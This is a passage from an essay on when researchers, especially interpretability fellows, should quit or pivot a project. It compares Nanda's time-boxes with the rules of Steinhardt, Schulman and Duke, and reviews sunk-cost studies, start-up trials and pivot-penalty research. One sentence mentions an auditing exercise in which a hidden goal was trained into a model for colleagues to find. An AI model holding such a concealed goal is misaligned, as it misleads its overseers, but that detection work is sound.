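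David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab that Nanda recommends to prospective PhD students, made a related argument at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells how Galileo won a pay rise by showing the Venetian senate distant ships through his telescope, then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo hoped to contribute to the great scientific debates of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the post.

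The story supports working without a practical aim, but it is weak evidence against time-boxes. Galileo first saw Jupiter's moons in January 1610 and realised within about a week that they were circling the planet. He would have met a two-week deadline, and anyone with a good enough telescope could check his result.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, objects to the proxy tasks themselves. Its author, who goes by Yogesh, imagines two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving some measure of its behaviour. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the pragmatic approach makes it compete with simpler methods that ignore them. Yogesh fears that researchers will end up using the second scoreboard to choose which lines of research to continue, whether or not the work taught anyone how models work.

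The DeepMind team had given a partial answer five months earlier, when it wrote that proxy tasks can measure understanding. In one of its examples, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues to find it. The reasoning-model project is another good example. It measured the percentage of performance recovered, and the difference between 76% and 11% was evidence about what different kinds of training teach a model.

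Sparse autoencoders are a better example of Yogesh's worry. They did worse than linear probes at detecting things researchers had already defined, which is easy to score, but they did well at finding the unexpected. That is much harder to score, because nobody can write a test before knowing what there is to find. The team noticed this strength and still uses the technique for it, but a scholar with two weeks to produce a quantitative result might have missed it.

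## Other rules for quitting, and studies of people who change direction

Other writers on when to quit disagree with Nanda, and with each other, about whether people more often quit too early or too late. Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, which Nanda recommends, is mostly about finding out early that a project can't work. Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, warns that researchers more often give up too soon. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, wrote *Quit* for people who hold on too long.

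| Rule | What triggers the decision | Who makes it | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | A timer, the end of a sprint, or hours or days without learning anything | The researcher, often under pressure from a mentor | Staying too long |
| Steinhardt | A necessary step fails, or a strong argument shows that it will | The researcher | Finding out late that the project is doomed |
| Schulman | A look back over several months of work | The researcher | Leaving too early |
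| Duke | A deadline passes without the agreed result | The person doing the work, in advance and ideally with an outsider | Staying too long |

### Steinhardt: find the failures first

Steinhardt used to start with the easy parts of a project, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan, including the easy parts. Now he starts with the steps that give the most information per unit of time, which are usually the ones most likely to fail soon.

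Take a made-up project with two necessary steps. Step A takes ten days and has a 90% chance of success, while step B takes two days and has a 50% chance. If both work, the project takes 12 days in either order. But if the first step fails, the researcher can skip the second, so the average time depends on the order:

- A first: 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days
- B first: 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days

Doing B first saves nearly five days on average, and the project is exactly as likely to succeed.

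With more steps, the researcher can divide each step's chance of failure by the time it takes and start with the highest result. Here that is B, at 25% per day, compared with 1% per day for A. Sorting the steps this way gives the best order because swapping two neighbouring steps changes only the expected time spent on those two. Steinhardt thinks this kind of calculation becomes intractable beyond two steps because the number of possible orders grows so fast, but the researcher doesn't need to compare them all.

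This assumes that failure becomes apparent only at the end of a step. Steinhardt also gives a version in which failure can appear at any moment, at a rate of −ln(p)/T for a step that takes time T and succeeds with probability p. The two versions can order tasks differently. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The first version puts the easy task first and the second puts the hard one first, both by a small margin. Which version is right hardly matters, since Steinhardt admits that nobody can estimate these probabilities well.

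He expects larger gains from "de-risking", which means finding a low-effort way to learn whether a step is feasible before doing it properly. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before working on the rest. Someone building a system with one difficult component can first test the system with a stand-in that is given information the real component wouldn't have, such as the test answers. If the system still performs badly, there is little point in building the real component.

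Steinhardt wants more evidence than Nanda does before he gives up on an idea. He doesn't count a feeling that it won't work, or a loss of motivation after a few failures, as evidence. He points out that a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an approach. By that standard, two days without learning anything should lower a researcher's confidence only slightly, yet Nanda would advise them to seriously consider a pivot. When Steinhardt feels pessimistic, he tries to show that the approach can't work, and if he fails, he often ends up more optimistic than before.

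His standard suits mathematics, where a single counterexample can rule out a technique. Arguments that conclusive are rare in neural network research, and someone who waited for one could spend a whole fellowship on a bad idea. A time limit is a reasonable substitute, but researchers should still ask why an approach failed before they leave it. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he noticed that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had all the data he needed after a couple of weeks. His experience is a good reason to do Nanda's weekly review and to use it to look for a common cause of recent failures.

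### Schulman: finish more of what you start

John Schulman, who developed the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, wrote his guide in 2017 for newcomers on an OpenAI fellowship. He worries about a common situation in which a researcher is partway through the long slog of getting an idea to work when a more exciting idea comes along. They switch, get disappointing first results, and find that the new idea needs a long slog too. Schulman would still try the new idea if it is quick to test and could be very valuable.

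His check is to look back over several months of work. He expects plenty of small dead ends, but most of the time should have gone into projects that produced something, such as a paper or a blog post. If a large share went into projects that were dropped for a newer idea before they had clearly failed, the researcher should work on follow-through. By this standard, a researcher in a 12-week fellowship would spend more than six weeks on the work that ends up in the paper, which leaves room for a failed sprint or two at the beginning but not for a pivot every fortnight.

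Schulman also warns that a good idea can show no promising results because of one wrong detail. That can conflict with the DeepMind team's two-week limit. Counting attempts as well as days would help, because researchers learn much less about a method from two weeks on one version than from two weeks on ten.

Schulman gives an example from his own PhD, when he was using policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods, to teach simulated robots to run. DeepMind then got impressive results on Atari games with a different method, Q-learning, and many researchers rushed to improve on it. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and decided it was wrong for his problem, so he kept working on policy gradients, which led to PPO. His example may not be typical, since researchers whose persistence led nowhere are less likely to write guides.

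### Duke: agree in advance when to stop

Duke's "kill criteria" are conditions, set in advance, under which a person will stop. On the podcast Coaching for Leaders, she recommended that they include both a state and a date, meaning a result to reach and a deadline for reaching it. People should set them early because they judge badly in the moment. Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It’s Time to Quit* describes her view that people often dig in and work harder when the signs point to quitting. Her poker example is a loss limit, such as leaving the table after losing $2,000.

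A researcher who thinks that chat models store a summary at the closing marker could write: "If blocking access to the marker hasn't changed at least four of 12 answers by Friday, I'll drop this hypothesis." With that rule, they can't decide on Friday that one changed answer is encouraging.

The DeepMind team's time-box, with its single extension, is close to a kill criterion, except that an exploring researcher can choose the proxy task late. A kill criterion must be set at the start, which helps when a researcher is testing a hypothesis and knows what success would look like. During exploration, a criterion written on the first day would be mostly guesswork.

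Duke told Russell, in *Goals Should Come With a Warning*, that people can't foresee everything, so they should keep checking the costs and benefits and set new criteria. It would be wise to do this before a deadline, not just after missing one.

She also recommends having a "quitting coach". Coaching for Leaders lists the steps that Ron Conway, a startup investor, follows with struggling founders. He tells them to consider quitting. When they object, he agrees that they can turn things around, gets them to define what success would look like in the near future, and arranges to talk again. Research mentors could easily do the same. A researcher who is sure about a failing idea would get more time, but would also have agreed on what failure would look like, which would make the next conversation easier.

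### Do people really hold on too long?

Psychologists have studied this under the name "escalation of commitment", which means putting more into an effort when doing so is no longer rational. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the research on its causes more than 35 years after research on the subject began. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of over 160 studies that found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time.

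Roth, Robbert and Straus reached a similar conclusion in 2015 from 98 estimates of the sunk-cost effect, which is the influence of resources already spent and unrecoverable on a person's decisions. The effect was clear, but its size depended on the type of decision. They distinguished decisions about using something already paid for, such as a ticket, from decisions about whether to put more into something unfinished. A researcher deciding whether to continue a thread faces the second type.

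This evidence supports Nanda's worry about rabbit holes, but it has some large gaps. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that most of the experiments used hypothetical scenarios. Most also asked for a single decision, while a researcher decides again every day or week.

Researchers also invest mainly mental effort, and the evidence on effort is mixed. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe an apparent sunk-cost effect for mental work that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce. They add that earlier studies of effort looked only at the first type of decision. The two preregistered experiments in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found that people persisted more after they or a partner had put in effort, and when they thought their partner could see their decision. The experimenters hadn't predicted the effect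 of being seen, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds in research, the pairs in Nanda's stream may find it harder to drop a thread than someone working alone would, which is another reason to ask someone with no stake in the thread.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that what looks like a sunk-cost error in an individual often isn't one, and that a bias towards carrying on may help people learn. It finds convincing examples of the error mostly in organisations. For a beginner, an extra week spent getting unstuck may be worth more than the project itself.

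None of this settles the disagreement between Nanda and Schulman. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* defines escalation as beginning with bad news about a course of action. Experiments that start with bad news can show people staying too long with a failing project, but not how often people abandon a good one.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

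The best experimental evidence on quitting and pivoting comes from start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials with 759 firms in total, two in Milan, one in Turin and one in London. All the founders took a free business course with the same number of sessions on the same topics, and each instructor taught both the treatment and control groups.

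About half of the firms, chosen at random, learned to use the material as a scientist would. They wrote down a theory of why their business should work, drew hypotheses from it, tested them, and revised their beliefs. The control group learned the same tools, such as interviews, surveys and experiments, but used them however they liked.

One founder in the first group sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers want a solution to their problem and don't care about technical details. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as ordinary products.

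Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. They counted a pivot as radical if the firm made a major change to what it offered or to whom.

| Outcome | All firms | Effect of the scientific training |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the project | 34% | +9.8 percentage points |
| Pivoted radically once | 24% | +8.3 percentage points |
| Pivoted radically more than twice | 6% | −3.7 percentage points |
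| Average revenue | About €15,800 | +€7,000 |

The training made founders more likely to give up. They also gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. That figure comes from an analysis of all 759 firms, most of which never closed, so it probably reflects how many firms closed as well as how quickly.

Across all four trials, the training hardly changed the average number of radical pivots, although the first trial, with 116 firms, had suggested an increase. More of the trained founders pivoted exactly once, and fewer kept changing direction. Camuffo and colleagues think that a theory helps founders rank their ideas and try the best one first. When that idea fails, the alternatives look worse, so after a pivot or so founders are more inclined to stop than to search further. The training may also make founders more skeptical of ideas in general. Camuffo and colleagues didn't test these explanations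 directly.

The revenue result is less certain because many of the firms earned nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million, and a few such firms can shift an average a lot. Trained founders earned more in all four trials, but Turin was the only trial where the difference was statistically significant on its own. It is also unclear how many of the closures were good decisions. Camuffo and colleagues see the closures as a benefit because they free up time and money, but the researchers did not measure what the founders did next.

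For researchers, the trials support Nanda's advice to write down a hypothesis and look for the quickest test that could prove it wrong. They provide no evidence for his timetable, because the course did not teach founders to work to timers or deadlines. They also count somewhat against making a pivot the default every two weeks, since the founders who learned to test their ideas were less likely to pivot repeatedly.

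The comparison is loose, because a founder's radical pivot changes the whole business, which is more like leaving a research project than dropping a thread within one. The same course might also help researchers less, since they have usually had some training in testing hypotheses. But Nanda's complaints about sloppy scepticism in his field suggest that many of them could still benefit from it.

### When the new problem is far from the old one

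The further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work seems to have. Hill and colleagues found this pattern in *The pivot penalty in research*, a 2025 paper in *Nature* that covers millions of papers and patents. For scientific papers, they measured the size of a pivot by how much the journals cited in a new paper differed from those the same author had cited before.

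*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which assesses the study under an earlier title, praises the data but finds that the study explores the benefits of pivoting too little. It also raises other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Timing could matter a great deal to someone who leaves a crowded area early and gets credit only after others follow.

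A pivot at the end of a two-week sprint would barely register on this measure. Someone who switches from studying how chat models summarise a message to studying how they backtrack will cite many of the same journals. The thread they dropped will probably never become a paper, so it won't appear in the data. The penalty is more relevant to Nanda's six-monthly question about careers, and to people who enter interpretability from a distant field. They should expect their first papers to do worse, which is a reason not to make such a move often.

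*Exploit or Explore?* is closer to the choice between threads. It studies how large structural biology labs divided their effort among projects, each aiming to find the three-dimensional structure of a molecule. Labs could work on a project partly to learn whether it was worth more effort. In simulations without this exploration, the labs produced substantially less and received fewer citations.

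That result supports trying several threads before committing to one, as Nanda recommends. But the labs could choose from hundreds of thousands of similar projects and run many at once. They also had an unusually clear measure of success, since a trial either produced a structure or didn't. A pair of MATS scholars has perhaps three or four ideas and has to set one aside to try another, so they give up more for each trial and learn less from it about the next.
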